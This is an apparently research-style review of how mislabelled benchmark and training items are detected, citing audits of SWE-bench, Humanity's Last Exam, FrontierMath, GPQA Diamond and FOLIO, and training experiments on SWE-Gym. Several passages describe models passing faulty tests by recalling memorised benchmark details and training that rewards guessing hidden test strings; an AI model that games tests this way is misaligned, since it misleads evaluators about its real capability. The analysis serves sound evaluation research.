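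Other projects did check the labels. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), people reviewed models' errors on a range of benchmarks and cleaned up the faulty questions. These questions had caused between 0% and 93% of the models' apparent errors, depending on the benchmark. After the cleanup, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9 on one benchmark, but only from 16.6 to 15.0 on another. These counts don't measure agreement between models, but they show that the share of errors caused by faulty questions has to be measured separately for each benchmark.

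*The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, used agreement among models to decide which labels to check. A solution has to fit three clues, and the researchers found that some answers marked wrong did fit all three. The models had given 18,866 different answers that were marked wrong, too many to read, so the researchers reviewed every one that occurred at least six times. They added the valid ones to the accepted answers and rescored all the models, without having to remove any puzzles. The answers they reviewed were the ones most likely to inflate measured agreement.

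Questions about future events almost never have wrong labels, because the events settle the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 such questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation was about the same (0.78) on the 414 questions whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. However, forecasters' errors can be highly correlated without a shared misconception. Two forecasters who gave every event its true probability would make identical forecasts, so their errors would have a correlation of 1.

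### Shared errors on law and science questions

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random choices among three wrong options would probably give a figure well above a third. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random choices would give 67% when two models fail and 63% when three do. The share is always 100% when only one model fails, and it is unclear whether the average includes such questions.

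The fifteen-model vote matched the label on 84.3% of the 305 questions and contradicted it on about 48. A contrary-majority filter could therefore discard up to 48 questions. An all-fail filter would discard only 5, because at least one model matched the label on the other 43. Most of the 48 labels are probably right, since legal specialists reviewed every question before the test. A later review of the ten hardest questions found one with a defective option, one that was ambiguous and one that depends on a contested doctrine.

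The models' answers clustered more by ability than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But this comparison includes correct answers, so two accurate models would look similar even if their errors were unrelated.

Repeated samples from one model can be just as misleading. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed results from a graduate course whose members had models answer each question in GPQA Diamond 50 times. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. With GPT-4.1, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer contradicted the label. A filter that discards a question when at least 80% of the answers agree on something other than its label would therefore have discarded about 37% of the questions. Ding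 suspected that a minority of the questions were ambiguous or mislabelled, so most of the discarded questions probably had correct labels. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and a stronger model would contradict fewer correct labels.

Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. Their preferences for certain answer letters would predict only 27% to 38%. Each comparison is based on only 12 to 15 questions, and for the most capable Claude model the difference could be due to chance. All four models missed six questions. On one of these, the label is B and every model answered D, which could be a shared error or a wrong label.

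### Errors that come from the test format

Some shared errors come from how the models were tested rather than from the subject of the questions. Models that lack a fact should miss every question that depends on it. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions missed together in this way and traced most of what turned up to how the tests were run.

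The first experiments asked one model the same questions many times. No groups of questions appeared in the twelve runs where every answer had its own random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices), but groups appeared in all three runs where the questions in each pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. A shared seed can, for instance, push many answers in the same pass towards the letter B. It doesn't change the chance of missing any one question, so it would not change a filter's average losses, but it can make those losses vary more from run to run.

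Ali also gave 500 questions to 24 models. Apart from differences in overall ability, the strongest grouping followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the grouping followed the letters, not the questions. It depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then counted a model as correct on a question only if it got the question right with the answer at each of the four letters. The marginal grouping that remained came from a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

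These results limit what one can conclude from shared errors, but they don't contradict the leaderboard figures. Ali tested which questions models miss together, not whether they choose the same wrong option, and a misconception that affects only one question doesn't create a group of questions missed together. The test can also overlook real gaps in knowledge. In simulations, it usually detected a second ability when it was as strong as overall ability, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong.

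Other models also prefer certain answers. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 1,348 models on Big Bench Hard to map the questions, placing them close together when the same models tended to get them right. Neighbouring questions often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No". Across four benchmarks, the pattern was stronger when scoring used the option's letter instead of its text. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but removing the estimated effect of these preferences moved them hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

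A pipeline can guard against letter preferences by asking each question several times with the options in a different order. Ding tried three orders on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer was the same option in all three orders on 56% of the questions, compared with 35% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. A contrary-majority filter could ignore any majority that changes with the order of the options. This requires more model runs, but adding models that prefer the same letters would not solve the problem.

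### Choosing models that make different errors

A team that wants a more independent panel needs a way to find models that err differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one by comparing how models write. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a file compressor to measure how much each pair of models' replies had in common. When two texts share many patterns, a compressed file containing both is only a little larger than a compressed file containing one. They also compressed scrambled versions of the replies to subtract the similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often.

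They then tested the models on ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, adjusting for the agreement expected by chance given how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. Pairs that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers, even after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The rank correlation between how differently a pair wrote and how often it shared wrong answers averaged −0.22, and was −0.34 on GPQA Diamond. Agreement was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

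The difference is useful, but even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. A correlation of −0.34 leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained. Tieman and Markou did not build panels from dissimilar models, so it remains untested whether choosing models for their dissimilarity would reduce a filter's losses.

### Questions on which a common belief is wrong

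A contrary-majority filter does the most damage when a correct label contradicts a common belief, because models can learn the belief from the many texts that repeat it and then outvote the label. But models don't repeat every error in their training data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59% of the time, while models with 26 million parameters or fewer did no better than chance on the main dataset. This is probably because correct solutions follow the same rules from one problem to the next and random errors don't. The paper notes that the preference for correct answers may fail when errors are consistent with one another. Common misconceptions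 are consistent in this way, since the people who hold one all give the same wrong answer. The experiment used small models and artificial data, so it suggests a possible mechanism but doesn't measure how often large models repeat misconceptions.

Partial knowledge can make a model more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that 189 models gave to each option on 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. In one school science question, the correct answer is the Sun, but models with partial knowledge tend toward Saturn. The researchers call a wrong option informative if it is the most likely choice for models at some level of ability. Newer benchmarks tend to have more of these options, and many recent ones average more than one per question. The researchers measured immediate answers, with step-by-step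 reasoning turned off, so models that reason first may choose these options less often.

This creates a problem for Land and Bikel's test, which treats a label as suspect if stronger models match it less often. On a question with a tempting wrong option, the weakest models may guess at random, somewhat better models may choose the tempting option, and only the best may find the right answer. If the panel has none of these best models, its stronger models will match the label less often than its weaker ones, just as they would if the label were wrong. Researchers call such a decline in larger models *inverse scaling*. Adding a much stronger model could reveal that the label is right, but that is impossible when the panel already contains the strongest model available.

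TruthfulQA, a benchmark published in 2022, tests how much models mimic human falsehoods. It was one of ten benchmarks that Tieman and Markou used, and on all ten, pairs of models whose writing was less similar shared fewer wrong answers. Only four of the ten results were precise enough to rule out there being no relationship, so this is weak evidence that a more varied panel would wrongly flag fewer labels that contradict popular falsehoods.

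Recent models still share mistakes of this sort. Six of seven chose walking to the car wash, though the question needs no specialist knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, two of the five questions that all fifteen models missed had "both" or "none" as the correct option, and the models tended to choose a specific, plausible alternative instead. Each of these questions came with a documented legal basis, such as an article of a statute, so a lawyer could check the label against the law without looking at the models' answers.

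## Expert audits of the items that models fail

The most direct way to learn what a filter would discard is to have experts examine the items that models fail. Several benchmarks have had such audits, and the share of items that reviewers judged faulty ranges from about 8% to 87%. Much of that spread comes from how each team chose the items and what its reviewers counted as a fault.

### Tests that reject correct programs

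SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, a model gets a problem report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem without seeing the tests that grade the change. Some tests check that the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The project's developers wrote the tests to check one particular solution.

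OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second audit of tasks that had passed this review. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently examined each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI does not say whether they saw o3's attempts.

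In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests require a particular implementation that the description does not specify. In another 26, they check for features that the description does not mention. The other seven have various problems.

One of the 49 comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user had complained that the diagrams ignored *type hints*, the notes in the code about what kind of value each variable should hold. A correct solution can fail as follows:

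1. The model changes the tool so that its diagrams show the type hints, as the user asked.
2. Pylint's developers had solved the problem with a new function called `get_annotation`. The user's report doesn't mention this name, so the model has no reason to use it.
3. The developers' test file begins by importing `get_annotation`. The model's version has no such function, so the import fails.
4. Python stops reading the file at that point and runs none of its tests. The model fails the task.

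All the models on a panel could solve this problem and still have a pass rate of zero. The other common fault appears in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, whose developers fixed three problems in a single change. The task describes only one of them, a missing solution to a certain kind of equation, but the tests cover all three. Models often fix the described problem and fail the tests for the other two.

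Discarding every task that o3 did not solve consistently would therefore have a flag precision of 59%, and would delete 56 tasks in which at least six engineers found nothing wrong. Those 56 are at least 13% of the sound tasks, even if all 362 tasks outside the audit are sound, and they are probably among the hardest. An all-fail filter would discard fewer tasks, because o3 solved some of the 138 in some of its runs. It would probably also be more precise, since nearly every attempt fails a test that requires a name the task doesn't mention. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 74% for never-solved tasks in SWE-Gym is consistent with this, but OpenAI gives no breakdown by pass rate.

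### Passing a faulty test from memory

A model can also pass a test that it should almost certainly fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

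To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) could reproduce the developers' original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

With GPT-5.2 on the panel, an all-fail filter would keep all 31 of these tasks. Training on them would reward a model for recalling or guessing a hidden name, but not for solving the problem in its own way. So if a model may have seen a label before, its agreement with the label is weak evidence that the label is right.

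Memorized labels would also distort Land and Bikel's comparison of stronger and weaker models. Newer models tend to be stronger, and their training data is more likely to include a public benchmark. If they match a faulty label because they memorized it, the comparison will classify the item as hard but correctly labeled.

### Two reviews of the same flags

After this audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, and OpenAI wanted to know to what extent the remaining failures were due to the models. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

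An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to each task's code ran tests and studied the failed attempts, repeating this several times. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review confirmed 200 of the flags (70%). In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They had to form a view from the description, the tests and the developers' solution before they used the filter's analysis. They confirmed 249 flags (87%).

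Most of the difference comes from tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%, or about 30. It is a real fault, but it doesn't make correct solutions fail, so it can't explain why a panel fails a task. Without these tasks, the two reviews confirm about 180 and 170 flags, a precision of roughly 60% in both cases. (These are approximate, because the engineers often found several faults in one task.)

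None of the 286 flagged tasks had "not broken" as the engineers' most common verdict. Either the filter rarely flagged sound tasks, or engineers who study a suspect task for long enough will usually find something to object to. Mixing in some of the 445 unflagged tasks would have helped distinguish these explanations by showing how often the engineers called an unflagged task broken, but OpenAI does not describe doing this.

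### A benchmark made of failed items

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept a question only if the models they tried on it failed. An all-fail filter using those models would therefore have thrown away every question in the exam, so an audit of the exam comes close to measuring that filter's precision.

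Choosing questions this way raises the share of wrong labels, because models will fail almost every mislabeled question but only some of the correctly labeled ones. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them mislabeled, and the models fail all 50. The table shows what is left after removing the questions the models solve.

| Correctly labelled questions the models solve | Questions kept | Share of kept questions with wrong labels |
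|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |

The submissions are equally good in every row. Because better models remove more of the correctly labelled questions, they make the exam less reliable and an all-fail filter more precise.

Expert reviewers checked the questions that survived, which should have removed some of the errors. But they had at most five minutes per question and did not have to verify the answer in full. Five minutes is very little time to check a question whose solution may depend on specialist literature or a long calculation.

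FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the exam's chemistry and biology questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that published research contradicted the answer or showed it to be misleading in about 29% of cases. The exam's organizers then did their own check and found a rate of 18%. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Phan and colleagues report how often experts disagreed with an answer, and an expert may know of a published result that conflicts with an answer and still think the answer is right. Their paper also gives disagreement rates of 15.4% and 25%.

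Even at the 29% error rate, a filter that discarded all the questions would have deleted more than two good questions for every bad one. At the organizers' rate, it would have deleted more than four.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution. Several models also made eight attempts at each question. In-house experts reviewed the outside verdicts and how the models' answers compared with the label, then accepted only 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the in-house experts settled on a final version for 1,143 of them. They could not decide about the remaining 689.

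Fewer than 1,143 labels were wrong, because the count includes questions with a correct answer but a faulty written solution, which benchmarks don't usually score. The change in models' scores gives an estimate of the share of questions where the problem or the answer changed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.0 percentage points on text-only questions of this kind and by 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If the unchanged questions contributed nothing to the rise, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the six other models in the results, and 24% and 29% for the other two. The estimate falls between the organizers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, although it covers every subject and includes faulty questions as well as wrong answers.

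GPT-5.2 matched the label on 14% of those questions before they were corrected and on 52% afterwards. By the same calculation, it matched about 40% of the others. The corrected questions were therefore easier for GPT-5.2 than the rest of the exam, which suggests that many of them had been included because their labels were wrong. However, some of the improvement could have a different cause, because the people who made the corrections knew how models had answered.

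Experts can't always sort items into right and wrong, as the 689 undecided questions show. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, reviewers in mathematics and biology could usually decide whether an answer was correct, and they judged nearly 40% of the answers wrong. Reviewers in physics, engineering and the humanities marked about two thirds to three quarters of the answers uncertain.

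### Errors in research-level mathematics

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (*FrontierMath*, 2024) also gave a random sample a second review and estimated that about 1 in 20 problems had errors.

That estimate was much too low. In May 2026, an update to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June, after a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Together these make up 42% of the problems, about eight times the first estimate.

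Epoch AI does not report how many flags its human reviewers rejected, so one cannot calculate the precision of the AI-assisted review. A third of 350 is about 117, and the final number of faulty problems was 147, so the later work must have added at least 30. Perhaps the reviewers found more errors, or they also corrected errors that were not fatal.

The gap between 5% and 42% also shows that a second opinion can be of little use on a very hard item. A mathematician who doesn't have days to solve a problem can check that the official solution looks sensible, but may miss the same subtle mistake that its author missed.

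The hardest problems were no more likely to be faulty than the others. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier (38%) and 128 of the 300 in the lower tiers (43%). But it removed 14% of the hardest tier and less than 2% of the rest. Overall, nine out of ten faulty problems needed only a correction. If a filter deletes these, it loses hard and useful problems, even though it is right that their labels are wrong.

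An all-fail filter, which discards every problem that no model solves, would have been of little use on this benchmark in 2024. Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Together they solved at most 12%, so the filter would have discarded at least 88%. Even if 42% of the benchmark's problems had errors at that point, more than half of those discarded would have been sound.

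### Failed items with correct labels

The labels on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, have proved more reliable. LabIndex, an online index of AI benchmarks, quotes a review by Epoch AI which estimated that about 8% of the questions (about 16) may be invalid and that at least 90% are valid.

Ding's filter based on GPT-4.1's repeated answers would have discarded about 37% of the questions, or 73. If about 16 questions are invalid, the filter would have discarded at least 57 valid ones, even if it caught every invalid one. Its precision is therefore at most 22%, and it loses at least 31% of the valid questions.

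Results from later models support this. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45% in September 2026, so it matched all but nine of the labels, including at least 64 of the 73 that GPT-4.1 consistently contradicted. Some of those matches may come from memory, since the questions have been public for years. If 16 questions really are invalid, Gemini matched the label on at least seven of them. It could have done so by luck, from memory, or because the label was still the most sensible choice.

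The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam selected only questions that the models they tested had failed. Gemini 3 Pro later matched about 40% of the original labels on the text-only questions. When no earlier model has solved an item, the best evidence that its label is correct may be that a later model reaches the same answer without access to the label.

### What flagged items cannot show

The results for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro cover only items that someone had reason to suspect, as does the finding that crowd workers confirmed 51% of confident learning's flags. These results measure the precision of the flags but not the *miss rate*, the share of faulty items that a filter fails to flag. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken includes no faults among the 445 unflagged tasks. If a tenth of those were also faulty, the engineers' count of faulty tasks would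 rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark, and the filter would have missed 15% of them.

Measuring both requires checking every item, or at least a random sample that includes items the models got right. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked every item in subsets of FOLIO and MALLS, two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. The label for "every human is mortal", for example, would be a formula stating that, for any *x*, if *x* is human then *x* is mortal. People wrote or helped to write the formulas in FOLIO. GPT-4 generated those in MALLS, and its developers described its test set as human-checked.

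Two reviewers with training in mathematics and logic each reviewed half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed on 9% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items about whether the original formula was correct, and settled these cases by discussion. They found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS items. Most errors were in valid formulas that misstated the sentence's meaning, for example by leaving out information.

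Brunello and colleagues also had models translate the sentences, and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the label. The strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the original labels on 140 FOLIO items (50.9%). Discarding the other 135 items as mislabeled would have had a precision of at most 87%, because only 117 labels were wrong. It would also have removed at least 18 of the 158 correct labels (11%).

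On MALLS, using the same filter to audit only the items Gemma failed would have missed at least eight wrong labels. Gemma matched 66 of the 100 original labels, but only 58 of the 100 were correct. Gemma may misread some sentences in the same way as GPT-4, which wrote the labels. It may also have learned the errors in training, since developers often train translation models on MALLS. Or the test may have led Gemma to the errors by giving it the names and symbols used in the original formula.

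Brunello and colleagues tried another approach, in which a model sees the label and judges whether it is correct, incorrect or uncertain. Gemma approved around half of each dataset, and over 97% of the approved formulas were right. The approved items would therefore make a training set with few wrong labels, but Brunello and colleagues warn that keeping only these may remove the most challenging items. Gemma called only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas incorrect, but it was uncertain about many others. If Gemma approved exactly half of FOLIO, it did not approve about 25 of the 158 correct formulas, or about 16%.

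They recommend using the verdicts to decide which items people should check first. In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, 90% of the FOLIO formulas were correct after the reviewer had checked a fifth of the items in this order. The reviewer would have to check 76% of the original dataset in random order to reach the same level.

| Audit | Items reviewed | How the team chose them | What reviewers knew of the models' views | Judged faulty |
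|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | Not consistently solved by o3 | Not stated | 59% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 of 731 | Flagged by an automated filter | Filter's analysis, after a first judgement | 87% |
| *HLE-Verified* | All 2,500 | Whole exam, which models had failed | How models' answers compared with the label | About 26% of text-only questions had a changed problem or answer |
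| FOLIO | All 275 in one part | Whole part | None of the evaluated models' outputs | 42.5% |
| MALLS | 100 of 1,000 test items | First in the file | None of the evaluated models' outputs | 42% |

### Reviewers who see the models' answers

The fourth column matters because reviewers may defer to a confident answer from several strong models, especially when checking it properly would take hours. Suppose a filter flags 100 items, 60 of which have wrong labels. If reviewers recognize all 60 errors but also side with the models on a quarter of the 40 correct labels, they will report a precision of 70% instead of 60%. They will also approve the deletion of ten correct labels, probably the ones for which the models' wrong answer is most persuasive. People who later check the same flags are unlikely to find the mistake if they have seen the same answers.

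To avoid this kind of bias, Brunello and colleagues did not show their annotators the outputs of the models they evaluated. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro saw the filter's analysis only after judging each task themselves. A team can also test its reviewers by including items whose labels it already knows to be correct. As a control for their models, Brunello and colleagues used 213 logic exercises that instructors had already validated. When a model revised these exercises, it introduced errors into at most 5% of them. Showing people the same exercises with a plausible wrong answer from a model would measure how often they accept the wrong answer.

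One correction in *HLE-Verified* shows how an audit could go wrong. It concerns *speculative decoding*, which speeds up a language model by having a smaller "draft" model propose several words at a time for the main model to accept or reject. The question is what share of the proposals should be accepted when someone checks the software by using the same model in both roles. The original label was "less than 1", because graphics processors carry out the two roles' calculations slightly differently, and the resulting rounding differences can cause an occasional rejection. Zhai and colleagues changed the label to "exactly 1", which follows from the formula for the acceptance rate when the two models are identical.

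The experts are right in theory, but an engineer who ran this check on real hardware could well see a rate slightly below 1, and might have written the question to test for that knowledge. Models that learned the formula from the same textbooks would all answer "exactly 1". If the question was about practice, the experts replaced a correct label with the wrong answer that most models would give.

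## Training runs that keep, drop or check the items no model solves

An expert audit can show how many of a filter's discarded items had correct labels, but not how much a model would have learned from them. Measuring that requires training the same model on different versions of a dataset and comparing the results. Zhang and colleagues did this with SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks from GitHub. They trained a model on the original tasks, on a version without the tasks the model never solved, and on tasks whose tests they had checked. Checking the tests produced a better model, while removing the never-solved tasks made no clear difference.

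### How the audit worked

As in SWE-bench Verified, hidden tests decide whether a model's fix for a reported problem passes. Zhang and colleagues audited these tests one *assertion* at a time. An assertion is a single check within a test, for example that an error message has a certain wording. The audit had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged whether an assertion could reject a correct fix. They saw the report, the tests, the developers' own fix and the relevant code, but not how often any model had solved the task.
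2. If either model flagged the assertion, each wrote an alternative fix that followed the report but differed from the developers' fix in the disputed detail.
3. The models ran the tests on these alternatives. A flag counted only if the tests rejected an alternative that its author considered a reasonable reading of the report.
4. If the models disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's alternative and they debated once. This step cleared 171 of the 374 tasks that reached it.

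Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative fix, but a model still has to judge whether that fix is correct, which is sometimes debatable. A user of MONAI, a medical-imaging library, reported that a function adds an unwanted dimension to arrays that have no dimensions. The report names the cause and illustrates it with an integer. One test also calls the function on the integer 5, so a fix that covers only arrays fails. One model judged that the report was only about arrays, and the other judged that the report's example already covered integers. Of the 1,091 tasks that the audit found faulty, 128 were counted on one model's verdict although the other model disagreed.

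Two of the researchers judged 45 flagged assertions without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that 33 checked something that neither the report nor the code settled. These were all 8 from never-solved tasks but only 25 of the 37 from tasks the model sometimes solved, so the audit may overstate the faults in sometimes-solved tasks.

In the original training set, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the sometimes-solved tasks. Human annotators in an earlier project, PAIChecker, had marked SWE-Gym tasks whose tests or fixes go beyond the issue report. Their labels show a similar gap, with 61% of never-solved tasks marked, compared with 21% of sometimes-solved tasks.

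These results also give a rare estimate of an all-fail filter's loss rate. Zhang and colleagues drew the original set from a pool of 1,413 tasks, which left out those the model always solved. The model never solved about 54% of the pool, and 71% of those tasks had a faulty test, compared with 18% of the rest. An all-fail filter would therefore remove about 82% of the faulty tasks, but also about 220 of the roughly 750 others, a loss rate of 29%. (Some of those 220 had a fault that Zhang and colleagues could repair by adding a requirement to the report.)

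More attempts help to separate tasks with faulty tests from tasks that are only hard. The model made 16 further attempts at each never-solved task, with a larger budget for each attempt. Tests were faulty in 79% of the tasks it still failed, compared with 34% of those it now solved at least once. Mistral used the same idea for *Magistral* when it had a stronger model retry the problems in a second pass.

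### Dropping tasks or checking them

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on sets of 512 tasks. The filtered set replaced the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with tasks that the model sometimes solved, which made it easier. The audited set contained only tasks that had passed the audit, 42 of them after a repair to the report. It was as difficult as the original set and also had 77 never-solved tasks.

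| Training set | Untrained model's pass rate on the set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 48.3% | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 ± 0.9 |
| Filtered | 56.8% | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 49.8% | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 ± 1.2 |

The last column gives the gain over the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over both benchmarks, with the standard deviation over three runs with different random seeds. The benchmarks share no code projects with the training tasks.

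Each set had only three runs, but every run on the audited tasks gained more (2.8 to 5.1 points) than any run on the original ones (0.4 to 2.3). The result for the filtered set is much less certain. One of its runs ended 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro, and without that run the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, more than the original set's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that dropping never-solved tasks does harm, though it suggests that dropping them works less well than checking the tests, since the audited set stays at least 1.6 points ahead of the filtered set if any single run is left out.

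The experiment may also understate how much computing time a pass-rate filter can save, because Zhang and colleagues had already limited never-solved tasks to 15% of the original set. On the full pool, more than half of the attempts would go to such tasks, so dropping them would free far more time.

### Why the filter made so little difference

The original set had 57 never-solved tasks with faulty tests. They made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards, which are the only ones GRPO learns from. Removing these tasks therefore saves time but barely changes what the model learns.

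The original set also had 85 sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests, and these tasks supplied 19.5% of the groups with mixed rewards. A pass-rate filter keeps all 85. In the filtered set, sometimes-solved tasks with faulty tests supplied 19.9% of the groups with mixed rewards.

One of these tasks, from the data-analysis library pandas, is to add a warning when users pass raw JSON text to a function. The report does not give the wording, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only this test. Training then favours recalling or guessing the sentence over fixing the problem. Across the task's recorded groups, 15 attempts failed only this test, and 11 of them passed once the researchers removed the check on the wording.

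A never-solved task with a faulty test can also mislead the model when an attempt occasionally passes. In one such task, from the library Moto, the report asks for a feature in one function, but the tests also require it in a second function that the report never mentions. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the report asked and received no reward. Only one attempt also changed the second function, and it was the only one rewarded.

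During training, 7.6% of attempts at the never-solved tasks that passed the audit earned a reward, compared with 0.8% for the never-solved tasks with faulty tests. The auditing models had not seen any pass rates, yet their verdicts separated tasks the model being trained could begin to solve from tasks it mostly could not. An all-fail filter would have deleted all the sound never-solved tasks, which supplied 6.9% of the audited set's groups with mixed rewards.

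The audited set may have done better because it had fewer misleading rewards, because it had learnable hard tasks, or both. Zhang and colleagues say that their runs cannot separate these explanations. Training on the audited tasks without the never-solved ones would help to separate them, but none of their training sets has this makeup. The filtered set had the largest share of useful groups (70.8%, against 65.9% for the audited set), so the share of useful groups does not explain the audited set's better result.

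The differences appeared late in training. On 100 development tasks, the model trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80. At that step, the model trained on the audited set scored 53.0%. Longer training might widen the gap, but Zhang and colleagues stopped at 80 steps. They also used only one model, one training recipe and one source of tasks, and the benchmarks they tested on contain faulty tests too.

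### Filtering by judged quality

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that filtering helped. To filter the tasks, a model explored each project's code and judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Tasks that another model had never solved were more often of low quality. Training on the tasks that passed the filter gave better results than training without the filter on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same results on SWE-bench Verified. The team shows these results only as curves, so the size of the gain is unclear.

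This is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found. A filter that reads the tests can remove a task that models sometimes solve if its test is faulty, and keep a task that no model solves if its test is sound. A pass-rate filter does neither. But the Qwen team's judge makes mistakes. The team compared its verdicts with human annotators' using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. When given the developers' fix, the judge scored 91% on whether the instructions were clear and 81% on whether the tests matched them.

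Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, also checked the tests, but they mostly found the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong fixes. They had a model write plausible wrong fixes, and on 5,351 of 17,861 tasks at least one of these passed. Training on 7,500 tasks that survived their checks gave better results than training on 7,500 that failed them. Zhang and colleagues' comparison was less extreme, because their original set was mostly sound. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept 4,889 tasks the same and only made their tests stricter. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the model trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

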